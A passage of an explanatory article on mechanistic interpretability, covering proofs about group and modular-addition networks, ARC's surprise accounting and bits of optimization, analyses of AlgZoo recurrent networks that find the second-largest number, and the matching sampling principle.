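Two earlier teams published accounts of these networks, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as mutually inconsistent explanations that both looked valid. One team found that each neuron's weights follow the entries of matrices that represent the group. The other found that the weights are constant across certain blocks of rearrangements. Wu and colleagues confirmed both observations and found a structure that accounts for them. In the simplest case, the network stores five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and rearranging the objects swaps these points around. The network has 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of points, including each point with itself. Each neuron lowers the score of answers that would bring its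 two points together. The correct answer brings each point together with itself, and the neurons for those pairs output 0, so its score is not lowered.

The structure also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the group much more often than another of the same dimension, which had been puzzling. The first needs only 5 points and so 25 neurons, while the second needs at least 10 points and 100 neurons.

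To test the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that labels each neuron and builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly. Because of the symmetry, running this network once gives the correct answer's lead for all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones, and counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than that limit.

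| Method, over 100 trained networks | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every pair | 100% | 2.20 s |
| The account with points, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| The same, only the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | not listed separately |
| The account with blocks | 0% | not listed |

The average of 50.4% combines two main groups of networks. The proof guarantees an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guarantees nothing for about half. The 55% that fit the explanation have an average guarantee of 91.7%, which contributes practically all of the overall average (0.55 × 91.7 = 50.4). In the networks that don't fit, Wu and colleagues found by inspection that some pairs of points have no neuron, or that a quantity that should be the same for all the neurons varies. The failed proofs revealed this gap in the explanation, since all 100 networks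 have the properties that the earlier teams described.

The 0% for the account with blocks is weaker evidence, because translating an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The speed-up is also modest. In theory it grows with the size of the group, which is 120 here, but in practice the proof ran about three times as fast as checking everything.

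### From a proof to a total in bits

For the group networks, the residual surprise in ARC's sum is easy to estimate. If someone takes a proved accuracy of 95% as a best guess, and the network is right every time, the residual surprise is 14,400 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 1,070 of the original 99,000 bits. The other term, the surprise of the explanation itself, is missing. The label that the program attaches to each neuron takes only a few bits, but it is surprising that the weights match the label. The program measures that match by calculation, which is counted as computing time rather than bits. Surprise accounting would need the probability of so good a match.

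For networks that add modulo a prime, the score depends heavily on how likely the observed weights are assumed to be by chance. For p = 59 the answers carry about 20,500 bits, so an explanation must total fewer bits than that to beat the lookup table. Naming the four frequencies takes only 14.5 bits, because there are 23,751 ways to choose four from the 29 available. The neurons add far more. For most of them, one frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the input weights and more than 98% in the output weights. Suppose, as a rough reference class, that each neuron's weights could have been any random pattern over the 59 numbers. Such a pattern has 58 free numbers apart from its average, and a single frequency uses two of them. The chance of a match this good is then about one in 2¹²⁵ for the input weights and, at the same frequency, one in 2¹⁵⁸ for the output weights. Over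 512 neurons that adds up to about 145,000 bits, seven times as many as the lookup table needs.

However, the neurons all read from the same table of number positions, so their inputs aren't independent. If that table contains only the four frequencies, each neuron has 8 free numbers instead of 58, and the same two matches add only 29 bits per neuron, or 15,000 in all. The total would also have to include bits for the shared table, for its counterpart on the output side, and for the match between the angles. If each output angle were twice the input angle only to within a sixteenth of a turn, that match would add another 2,000 bits. By these estimates, the rule could take far more bits than the lookup table or about as many, depending on the choice of reference class.

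A larger modulus p favours the rule, because the bits needed for the table grow slightly faster than the square of p, while the bits needed per neuron grow roughly in proportion to p. Even under the reference class that requires more bits, the rule for a network with 512 such neurons would need fewer bits than the table at a modulus somewhat above 300.

Yip and colleagues describe the angles as roughly uniform, a fact that is harder to score in bits than the others. It matters because the rectangles give a good approximation only if they cover the circle evenly. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring angles average 0.054 with a standard deviation of 0.049. Randomly scattered angles would have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to the mean, so the spacing is hardly more even than chance and should add almost no bits. But by a rough calculation, random angles with equal weights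 would typically give an error of about 0.26, and the actual error is 0.05. The weights must make up for the uneven spacing, and the explanation doesn't yet include how.

DeMoss and colleagues measured a total in bits. They rounded the trained weights and simplified the matrices as far as possible without changing the loss by more than a set tolerance, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. They added the surprise of the data under the simplified network to the size of the compressed file. Since running a network is deduction, which ARC doesn't count, this sum is also an upper limit on the total surprise of the best explanation.

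The file grows while a network memorises and shrinks when it starts to generalise. Without regularisation, the file stays large and the network never generalises.

DeMoss and colleagues plot their totals as curves without listing the values, so the totals can only be estimated roughly. Their method compresses 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. If naive compression leaves the 7.2 million bits of weights about as they are, the simplified network still takes 180,000 to 240,000 bits, two to three times as many as the table of all the sums. None of the compressed files was small enough to give a meaningful guarantee of accuracy on new sums, which DeMoss and colleagues attribute to the size of the networks and the small data set. The measure clearly detects that the network has become simpler, but it probably doesn't show that the rule takes fewer bits than the table.

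Later papers have made progress on the problem, but none gives a total surprise in ARC's sense. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) proves that two neurons are enough if they compute sines instead of ReLU, so the rule can be very short. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) idealises ReLU networks as combinations of cosine and square waves, and proves that the ideal versions almost surely add perfectly as the number of neurons goes to infinity. A full score would still have to count the bits for the difference between such an ideal and a particular trained network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reviews the proofs for adding and group networks and identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models.

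### Networks that memorise some of the answers

An explanation can also combine a rule with a lookup table. Suppose a network reproduces an entire addition table for p = 113 in which most entries are true sums and the rest are random wrong numbers. The natural explanation is the rule plus a list of exceptions. The list has to identify which pairs are exceptions and give the wrong answer for each. Each wrong answer takes log₂ 112 = 6.81 bits, a figure that also comes from arithmetic rather than an experiment.

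| Share of exceptions | Bits for the list of exceptions | Most the rule may add and still beat the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 87,100 |
| 1% | 1,900 | 85,200 |
| 10% | 14,700 | 72,400 |
| 50% | 56,200 | 30,900 |
| 90% | 84,200 | 2,900 |

There is no sharp boundary at which a table becomes the right explanation. As the network memorises more, the rule accounts for fewer answers and so saves fewer bits, but specifying it in the weights takes the same number of bits. If that number is 15,000, the rule would be worth including if half the entries were exceptions, but not if 90% were. In the 90% case, a researcher who applied the score strictly would report a lookup table, even though the network adds one pair in ten by rule.

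For a network that has only memorised its training sums, the 17,400-bit table is a good enough explanation of the 2,554 answers it was trained on. The network gets most of the other 10,215 pairs wrong. Those answers add nothing to the total if the behaviour to be explained is that the network gets its training sums right. If the behaviour is everything the network outputs, they add as many as 69,700 more bits, or fewer if someone finds a pattern in the mistakes.

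## Two recurrent networks with 10 and 32 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a total in bits for a trained network, which none of the work on networks that do addition had done. It did so when it released AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (here, the weights), each of which does one simple task on a short sequence. ARC offered the collection as a challenge to researchers who want a complete account of how networks work. It thinks they have put too much effort into understanding parts of enormous models, and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. The largest AlgZoo model that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

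ARC has spent the most time on the models that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the sequence 0.3, −1.2, 0.9, the second-largest number is 0.3, which is at position 0 because ARC counts positions from 0.

### The network

These models are recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one number at a time and carries a short list of values, the hidden state, from each step to the next. With d neurons in the hidden state and n inputs x₀, x₁, …, the whole network is

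h₀ = 0
hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1
scores = W_oh hₙ

At each step the network mixes the old hidden state with the new input and replaces any negative result with 0. After the last input, W_oh turns the hidden state into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With d neurons and n inputs, the three matrices contain d² recurrent weights, d input weights and n × d output weights. A network with two neurons and two inputs therefore has 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 parameters.

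The second largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the 10-parameter network only has to compare x₀ with x₁. ARC tested it on pairs of standard normal numbers, and it gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 pairs. The answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

Δ = score of position 1 − score of position 0

Δ should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. ARC wanted to deduce from the ten weights that Δ nearly always has the correct sign.

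### From ten weights to six regions

ARC first rescaled the neurons so that each input weight has magnitude 1, which makes it +1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. Doubling a neuron's value and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

The recurrent weights then follow a pattern. Each neuron has a negative weight on its own previous value, −a for the first neuron and −d for the second, and a positive weight on the other neuron's previous value, b into the first neuron and c into the second. The sizes a and d are at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. The output weights also have a regular pattern of signs. The first neuron raises the score of position 0 and lowers that of position 1, and the second does the reverse. If u and v are the sizes of these two effects,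 then

Δ = v × (second neuron) − u × (first neuron)

After the first input, one neuron holds the size of x₀ and the other holds 0. If x₀ is positive, the first neuron holds the size. After the second input, there are six cases, depending on the sign of x₀ and on which neurons ReLU has set to 0. The formulas follow from ARC's equations, and the colours match ARC's diagram of the regions.

| x₀ | Range of x₁ | Neurons above 0 | Δ | Colour |
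|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below ax₀ | Second | v(cx₀ − x₁) | Green |
| Positive | From ax₀ to cx₀ | Both | (ua + vc)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ | Yellow |
| Positive | Above cx₀ | First | −u(x₁ − ax₀) | Blue |
| Negative | Below bx₀ | Second | v(dx₀ − x₁) | Blue |
| Negative | From bx₀ to dx₀ | Both | (ub + vd)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ | Yellow |
| Negative | Above dx₀ | First | −u(x₁ − bx₀) | Green |

In every region, Δ is a positive multiple of x₀ minus a positive multiple of x₁. The coefficient of x₀ is smaller than that of x₁ in the blue regions and larger in the green regions, but Δ has the right sign throughout both. The difficult comparisons, where x₀ and x₁ are close together, all fall in the yellow regions. There the network gets every comparison right only if the two coefficients are equal, because otherwise Δ would not change sign exactly where x₀ = x₁.

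With the invented weights a = d = 0.5, b = c = 1.5 and u = v = 1, and inputs 2 and 2.05, the first neuron ends at 2.05 − 1 = 1.05 and the second at 3 − 2.05 = 0.95. Δ is therefore −0.1, and the network correctly picks position 0. If c is raised to 1.6, the second neuron ends at 1.15, Δ becomes +0.1, and the answer is wrong. Δ is now 2.1x₀ − 2x₁, so the network errs whenever x₁ is larger than x₀ by less than 5%.

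In the trained network, the two multiples in each yellow region agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. This is enough to calculate the error rate. Pairs of standard normal numbers are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, and multiplying both inputs by the same positive number never changes the answer. The error rate is therefore the share of a full turn that lies between the line x₀ = x₁ and the line where Δ actually changes sign. A mismatch of 1 part in 2¹¹ tilts the second line by about 1/2¹² of a radian. There are two yellow regions, so the wrong directions cover about 1/2¹¹ of a radian out of 2π:

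1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. The analysis also led ARC to a network that is always right, with every recurrent weight equal to 1 or −1. Its two neurons end with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and the yellow regions disappear.

### ARC's 40 bits

ARC itemised the surprise of this explanation as follows.

- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, add 14 bits.
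- Which multiple is larger in each of the 4 blue and green regions adds 4 bits.
- The near-equality in each of the 2 yellow regions adds about 11 bits, or 22 together.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC estimated the residual surprise to be close to 0, because the calculated accuracy almost exactly matches the network's accuracy.

Rescaling adds no surprise, because it works for any weights. Deriving the six regions from the signs and sizes of the weights also adds none, because it takes only deduction.

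The residual here is a different quantity from the one for the Boolean circuit, where ARC added up the surprise of 256 separate outputs. This network has infinitely many possible inputs, and the behaviour to explain is a single number, its accuracy. Scoring the individual answers instead, knowing only that one in 13,000 is wrong, would leave a residual of about 0.0012 bits per answer, which is negligible for a hundred answers but comes to about 1,200 bits for a million.

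### Facts that ARC counted twice

Some of the 40 bits are for facts that follow from others on the list. In a blue or green region only one neuron is above 0, and the table shows that the ratio of the two multiples there is a, b, c or d. ARC had already counted a total of 4 bits for whether each of these is above or below 1. Hilton had ruled out this kind of double counting in a comment on *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise*, so the 4 comparisons of multiples in these regions should add no bits, and the total falls to 36.

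The total surprise can fall further. The output weights affect Δ only through u and v, so the explanation needs two signs instead of four. In the first yellow region, the ratio of the multiples is (ua + vc)/(u + v), a weighted average of a and c. If the average is 1 and a is below 1, c must be above 1, so the explanation needs only one comparison for the two weights. The same argument applies to b and d in the second yellow region. The explanation also doesn't need the signs of the recurrent weights, because the signs of b and c follow from these comparisons and the network would still work if a or d were negative.

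The last saving comes from swapping the two neurons. If the first neuron had input weight −1 and the second +1, with all the other weights exchanged to match, the network would give the same answers. The explanation requires only that the two input weights have opposite signs, which has even odds. That saves 1 bit. In a network with four interchangeable neurons, the same argument saves log₂(4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4.6 bits.

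| Fact | ARC's bits | Bits without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the 2 input weights | 2 | 1 |
| Signs of the 4 recurrent weights | 4 | 0 |
| Sizes of the 4 recurrent weights compared with 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Signs of the 4 output weights | 4 | 2 |
| Larger multiple in the 4 blue and green regions | 4 | 0 |
| Near-equality in the 2 yellow regions | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 40 | 27 |

The right-hand column is calculated from ARC's equations and keeps ARC's convention of even odds for each yes-or-no fact. Both columns score the same explanation of the ten-weight network, but they count its bits differently, which changes the total by a third.

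### Does the total match the bits of optimization?

ARC said that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the bits of optimization that selected this network, which would make the explanation a full understanding. It reasoned that training probably had to make the multiples in the yellow regions almost equal. This supports the 22 bits for the near-equalities, but not the other 18.

The ten weights take 320 bits to store, which is a very loose upper limit on the bits of optimization because a huge number of settings work equally well. Each neuron can be rescaled over a range of sizes without changing the accuracy, which depends only on a, b, c, d and the ratio of u to v. Accuracy puts just two precise conditions on these five numbers.

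A better estimate uses how often a network with random weights would do as well as the trained one. The network is small enough to work this out roughly on paper. Suppose we draw all ten weights from a standard normal distribution. The input weights must have opposite signs, and u and v must both be positive, which happens one time in 8. Given those signs, the ratios in both yellow regions must be close enough to 1, with a and d below 1. Averaged over the random weights, the chance of this is about one in 2²⁷. So about one random network in 2³⁰, or one in a billion, has an error rate of 1 in 13,000 or less, which gives about 30 bits of optimization.

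By the same calculation, each halving of the error rate takes 2 more bits, one for each yellow region. An error rate of 1 in 100 would take only about 16 bits. If the random weights were smaller than standard normal ones, the 30-bit figure would rise by a few bits, because b and c have to exceed 1 and would less often be that large.

ARC's 40 bits are therefore about 10 too many. The 27 bits are slightly too few, since large values of b and c are rarer than the even odds assume. Under the standard normal distribution, the shorter explanation comes to about 31 bits, almost exactly the bits of optimization. The two numbers agree because of how they are defined. The facts in the shorter explanation guarantee a low error rate, and a network without them can't have one, so the chance of drawing weights with those facts is nearly the same as the chance of drawing an accurate network. An explanation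 uses too many bits when it relies on facts that the behaviour didn't require, as ARC's did with the signs of a and d.

ARC trained the models to reduce cross-entropy, with a small penalty on large weights, rather than drawing networks at random or training directly for accuracy. Cross-entropy also rewards confidence in the right answer, and making u and v larger improves the network's confidence without changing any of its answers. Training therefore selected for more than the 30 bits that the accuracy needs, so we shouldn't expect an explanation of the accuracy alone to account for all of that selection.

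### Measuring the bits of optimization in larger networks

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) develops a numerical method for networks too large to work out on paper. The method starts from the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's outputs differ from the original ones by more than a set amount. The distances reached in many such directions give the size of the region around the trained network in which the behaviour stays nearly the same. The next step is to estimate the probability that randomly initialised weights land in that region. The surprise of landing there is also a description length in the MDL sense, the number of bits needed to send the network to someone who knows how its weights were initialised and would accept any other network from the same region.

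A few unusually long directions contribute nearly all of the volume, and a random sample nearly always misses them, so the simple estimate is typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by favouring directions in which the outputs change slowly, which they find using information that the training procedure already keeps. Their estimate is still more likely to understate the volume than to overstate it, and so to overstate the bits.

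For a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. That is nearly 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 it takes to store one. This may be partly because the starting distribution gives very little probability to weights that training has moved a long way. The total is too high to use as a limit for explanations, because a plain list of the weights would take fewer bits.

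The method also measures something slightly different from what ARC needs. Scherlis and Belrose mostly require the output probabilities to stay the same, but requiring only the same accuracy would allow far more variation. Doubling every output weight of the 10-parameter network would take it out of their region without changing any of its answers. The region also surrounds only one trained network, and leaving out the copy with the two neurons swapped adds 1 bit. They also consider regions defined by low loss, which are closer to ARC's idea but harder to measure.

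### An empty explanation that passes

The 10-parameter network shows a more basic weakness in the test. Someone could know that one random network in 2³⁰ is this accurate without having looked at the weights. Their explanation contains no facts and adds no bits, and the network's accuracy surprises them by 30 bits. The total is 30, which equals the number of bits of optimization, so by ARC's definition they fully understand the network.

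The same thing happened with the Boolean circuit, where knowing that 4.9% of the circuits always output TRUE gave a lower total than any real explanation. If the residual surprise and the bits of optimization refer to the same collection of random networks, the empty explanation always matches the budget. The total then doesn't distinguish it from the six-region explanation, which predicts the error rate and shows how to build a perfect network.

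One reply is that the figure of one in 2³⁰ takes work to find. It came from the analysis of the six regions, and finding it by drawing networks at random would take billions of attempts. ARC also asks for a mechanistic estimate, and before any analysis the natural estimate for a choice between two positions is 50% accuracy. How surprising 99.99% is to someone who guessed 50% depends on how uncertain they were about the guess. ARC's definition of residual surprise takes this uncertainty into account, but its post doesn't give a number for it for this network. If the uncertainty covers only the random choice of inputs, the surprise grows with every input tested and soon exceeds the number of bits in any explanation. The empty explanation then fails, as it should, but the total again depends on the number of inputs.

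### Four neurons and three inputs

The next model ARC analysed has four neurons and reads three numbers. It has 32 parameters (4 input weights, 16 recurrent weights and 12 output weights) and is 98.5% accurate.

A region-by-region analysis of the 32-parameter network would be long. When the network reads x₀, its neurons can be in two states, depending on the sign of x₀. For each state, the four neurons can divide the possible values of x₁ into at most five ranges, which makes up to 10 combinations. The third input can divide each of those into at most 11 pieces, so there are up to 110 regions, versus 6 in the smaller network. ARC's explanation of the smaller network took nearly 7 bits per region. At that rate, 110 regions would take over 700 bits, compared with only 1,024 for listing all 32 weights. ARC didn't consider such an explanation adequate.

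It used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce both the computation and the surprise. The post doesn't list these symmetries or give totals in bits. For the full analysis, the Alignment Research Center refers readers to two sets of notes, "Symmetric RNNs" by George Robinson and "Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models" by Hilton.

The second largest of three numbers is the middle one, and it stays in the middle if all three change sign. Suppose the four neurons formed two mirrored pairs, with opposite input weights within each pair and matching weights elsewhere. The network would then give the same scores to 1, 2, 3 as to −1, −2, −3. An explanation would need to check only half the regions, but it would also have to count the surprise of the matching weights. After rescaling, there would be 8 matches among the recurrent weights and 6 among the output weights. Matching each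 to 1 part in 16 would take 4 bits, or 56 in all, and would save about 55 regions at several bits each. This does not show whether the trained network has this symmetry.

In the 10-parameter network, a symmetry of this kind would add more surprise than it removes. Three pairs of weights would have to match (a with d, b with c, and u with v), each to 1 part in 2¹¹, which adds 33 bits. Only one of the two near-equalities would then be left to account for, which saves 11 bits. Symmetries start to reduce total surprise when the number of regions grows faster than the number of weights that have to match.

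An approximate symmetry also introduces errors, because the two halves of the network aren't quite alike. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. With these, ARC could roughly match the efficiency of random sampling, whereas for the 10-parameter network a handful of operations matched the accuracy of tens of thousands of samples. ARC also used what it had learned to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy. This is good evidence that the researchers know a procedure for the task, but weaker evidence that they can explain the trained network, because an explanation also has to predict its errors on 1.5% of sequences.

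ARC says that it more or less fully understands the 32-parameter network but that this is "less clear" than for the 10-parameter one. ARC doesn't explain why in the post, but at least one difficulty is the lack of a tight limit to compare against. For the 10-parameter network, one can write down conditions that every accurate network must meet and work out how rare they are. Nobody has published such conditions for the 32-parameter network, so the only limit available is the loose one of 1,024 bits.

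### Why checking every region stops working

Each additional input multiplies the number of regions but adds only one row of weights to the output matrix. The simplest case to calculate is a network that still has two neurons as the sequence gets longer. From the third input on, each input can split a region into four, because each of the two neurons can be above 0 or not.

| Inputs | Most regions possible | Weights | Bits to list the weights |
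|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 320 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 384 |
| 4 | 96 | 14 | 448 |
| 5 | 384 | 16 | 512 |
| 6 | 1,536 | 18 | 576 |
| 10 | 393,216 | 26 | 832 |

These are upper limits, and a trained network may have fewer regions. But at 1 bit per region, the explanation's surprise could exceed that of the list of weights once the network has six inputs, and at 7 bits per region, once it has four. Beyond that point, the explanation can't match the bits of optimization, however accurate it is.

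The blow-up suggests that the facts in such an explanation can't all be independent. A few hundred bits of weights determine what happens in all 393,216 regions, so most of the checks must follow from the others, just as the 4 comparisons in the blue and green regions followed from the sizes of the recurrent weights. A careful accounting would add no bits for those checks. Identifying them is hard because it requires discovering why the regions agree, and someone can check the regions one at a time without learning that. Checking them this way also means doing every check, so the computing time grows at the same rate as the bits. ARC gave up on the approach for the next model it worked on, which had 16 neurons, ten inputs and 432 parameters.

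## A 432-parameter recurrent network that is still unexplained

The next AlgZoo network that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked on does the same task as the two smaller ones, but it reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons. Its 432 weights consist of 16 input, 256 recurrent and 160 output weights. Given ten standard normal numbers, it finds the position of the second largest 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

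Counting regions as we did for the smaller networks gives an upper limit of about 4 × 10³¹ regions, whereas a plain list of the weights takes 13,824 bits. ARC looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning, rather than checking regions.

### Five neurons that keep track of maxima

ARC again rescaled the neurons and found five whose incoming weights are nearly all close to 0, +1 or −1. If we round the weights to those values, the new value of each of the five depends only on the next input x and the old values of these five. ARC numbers the neurons from 0, and n₂ here means the old value of neuron 2.

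| Neuron | New value | What it holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ReLU(n₂ + n₄) | Largest number before the latest one |
| 4 | ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄) | How far the latest number exceeds that, if it does |
| 7 | ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x) | Largest number so far, minus the latest |
| 6 | ReLU(n₂ − x) | Largest number apart from the second-latest, minus the latest |
| 1 | ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x) | Largest number apart from the third-latest, minus the latest |

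The hidden state starts at 0, so "largest" always includes 0 among the candidates. After six negative numbers the largest so far is 0.

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the running maximum. When a new number arrives, neuron 2 becomes their old sum and neuron 4 becomes the amount, if any, by which the new number exceeds it, so the new sum is again the maximum. ARC proves this step by step with the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. Neuron 2 alone holds the maximum from before the latest number, and neuron 6 uses this to get a maximum that skips a number. Neuron 1 uses the difference between neurons 6 and 7 to skip a number one step further back.

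With the inputs 1, 3, 2 and 0.5, the rounded weights give these values:

| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the latest input, 0.5, to the last value of neuron 1 gives 2, the largest number if we leave out the 3. Doing the same for neuron 6 gives 3, the largest number if we leave out the 2. ARC calls these values leave-one-out maxima. They are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it.

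ARC extended the pattern by hand to a 22-neuron network that computes the leave-one-out maximum for each of the ten positions. This network is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one.

The five neurons cannot do the task alone. Suppose two sequences begin with the same six negative numbers, but one ends in 1, 3, 2, 0.5 and the other in 2, 3, 1, 0.5. With the rounded weights, all five neurons finish with the same values for both. But the second-largest number is at position 8 in the first sequence and position 6 in the second, so the trained network has to tell them apart with its other eleven neurons. All ten leave-one-out maxima are the same for the two sequences, so the handmade network must also keep some information about where the second-largest number was, and ARC's post doesn't explain how it does so.

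### What is still missing

The description of the five neurons covers their 5 input weights and 80 recurrent weights, about a fifth of the network. It is compact because 69 of the 80 recurrent weights are roughly 0. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections, and ARC didn't find a similar interpretation for them. It also couldn't match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. The handmade network does the task well, but the trained network may do it differently.

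The rounding also causes errors, which ARC hasn't accounted for. As a made-up example, suppose the weights that feed neurons 2 and 4 back into neuron 2 were 0.98 instead of 1. After eight more steps, the network would store a maximum of 2 as 0.98⁸ × 2, or about 1.7, and would treat a later 1.8 as a new maximum. Neuron 1 depends on four other neurons, each with its own errors, so ARC's approximations get worse for the more complex neurons.

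ARC considers this work insufficient because it doesn't lead to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The trained network is wrong on 4.7% of sequences, and an explanation has to predict roughly that figure from the weights. Someone who used the handmade network as a model of the trained one would predict a 1% error rate.

### Two readers' attempts

Two readers discussed the network in comments on ARC's post. One found that a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far fits the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 well. Its coefficients depend on how long ago the largest number arrived. This was progress because neuron 8 is not among ARC's five, but the reader acknowledged that it was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standard.

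The other reader, Keane, found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% if one sets every input except the largest two to zero. He also found that if the largest number comes first, each possible gap before the second largest leaves a different pattern of neurons at 0, whereas if the second largest comes first, the arrival of the largest sets a whole group of neurons to 0. In his account, the hidden state then moves along a spiral as further inputs arrive, and the output weights turn its angle on the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter of the size separates the two orders.

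ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would require deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs, and said he seemed to be getting close. Keane responded by calculating which neurons are above 0 at each step. Given that information, every step is linear, and the steps can be multiplied into a single matrix for each pair of positions. The largest eigenvalue of these matrices, which measures how much they amplify a value over repeated steps, was between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it came second.

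His formula takes only the two largest numbers as inputs, and the network makes no mistakes when given only those two. Its errors on ordinary sequences must come from the other eight numbers, which the formula leaves out, so an accuracy estimate based on the formula alone would be 100%. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate for this network that meets ARC's standard.

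### Squared error at a given amount of computing

ARC's standard for the 432-parameter network is a comparison with random sampling. Anyone can estimate the accuracy by running the network on N random sequences and counting the right answers. If the true accuracy is p, the expected squared error of that estimate is

p(1 − p) / N

Estimating an accuracy p from N random runs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N, which is 0.0448/N for p = 0.953. Any squared error can therefore be converted into the number of runs that would give the same error on average. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if its squared error is no larger than that of sampling with the same amount of computing.

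| Estimated accuracy | Error in percentage points | Runs that do equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, before any analysis | 85.3 | Less than 1 |
| 100%, the network is always right | 4.7 | 20 |
| 99%, the handmade network's accuracy | 3.7 | 33 |
| Any estimate that is off by 1 point | 1 | 448 |
| Any estimate that is off by 0.1 points | 0.1 | About 45,000 |

One run of the network takes 2,880 multiplications, so an estimate that is off by 1 point is competitive only if it takes fewer than about 1.3 million multiplications. This limit is hard to meet because the estimator has to track the joint distribution of 16 neurons through ten rounds of ReLU.

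A single estimate could be close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies. Wu had used the same test on his estimator for networks that find a maximum. ARC thinks it would be better to average over networks trained from different random starting points, but this takes more computation. ARC also released five more networks with the same architecture and says a good method should work on them too.

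ARC issued a public challenge to design a method that matches random sampling on the 432-parameter network. It would regard success as a major research breakthrough. It expects a solution would need to combine analysis of individual neurons with the region-by-region checks and symmetries that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this work.

### What counts as mechanistic

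The comparison would be pointless if the estimator could itself sample, so the Alignment Research Center (ARC) requires it to be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour looks like behaviour already seen. The rule applies to the whole network, its parts, and any complicated object derived from it.

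The post illustrates the rule with a question from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. Suppose the values of 1,000 of these numbers add up to −40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates −0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated. Under that assumption, the 1,000 checked values give no information about the rest, so it takes the rest to average zero, divides −40 by 2³⁰ and estimates about −0.00000004.

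If the values were related, the mechanistic estimate could be badly wrong, but ARC expects that someone could then point out the reason to the estimator. An estimator may also check numbers chosen at random, and it breaks the rule only if it treats them as representative.

### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC conjectured that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. This is the matching sampling principle. It concerns a network M with weights θ that takes two inputs, a context c and a further input x. The quantity to estimate is the network's average output over random x for a given c. The principle claims that every architecture has an estimator G, and that every setting of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

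- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- On average over random contexts, G's squared error is no larger than that of sampling:

  average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])² ≤ ε² × average over c of Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]

- G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the expected squared error of 1/ε² random samples. The explanation π is a string of bits that the estimator reads. It doesn't have to make sense to a person, and it could be as long and as opaque as the weights. ARC limits π's length partly for practical reasons and partly because it would be an "outrageous coincidence" if an object contained much more structure than its size.

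ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that sampling is a blind search, so if an estimator given π does worse than sampling, π must have left out some structure. This makes the principle hard to refute, because any failure can count as evidence of a missing explanation. A counterexample would be a network for which no short explanation works, which is difficult to prove while "mechanistic" has no definition. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an average-case version, in which the estimator only has to match sampling over random instances of an architecture. That version is easier to test, and most of ARC's results concern it.

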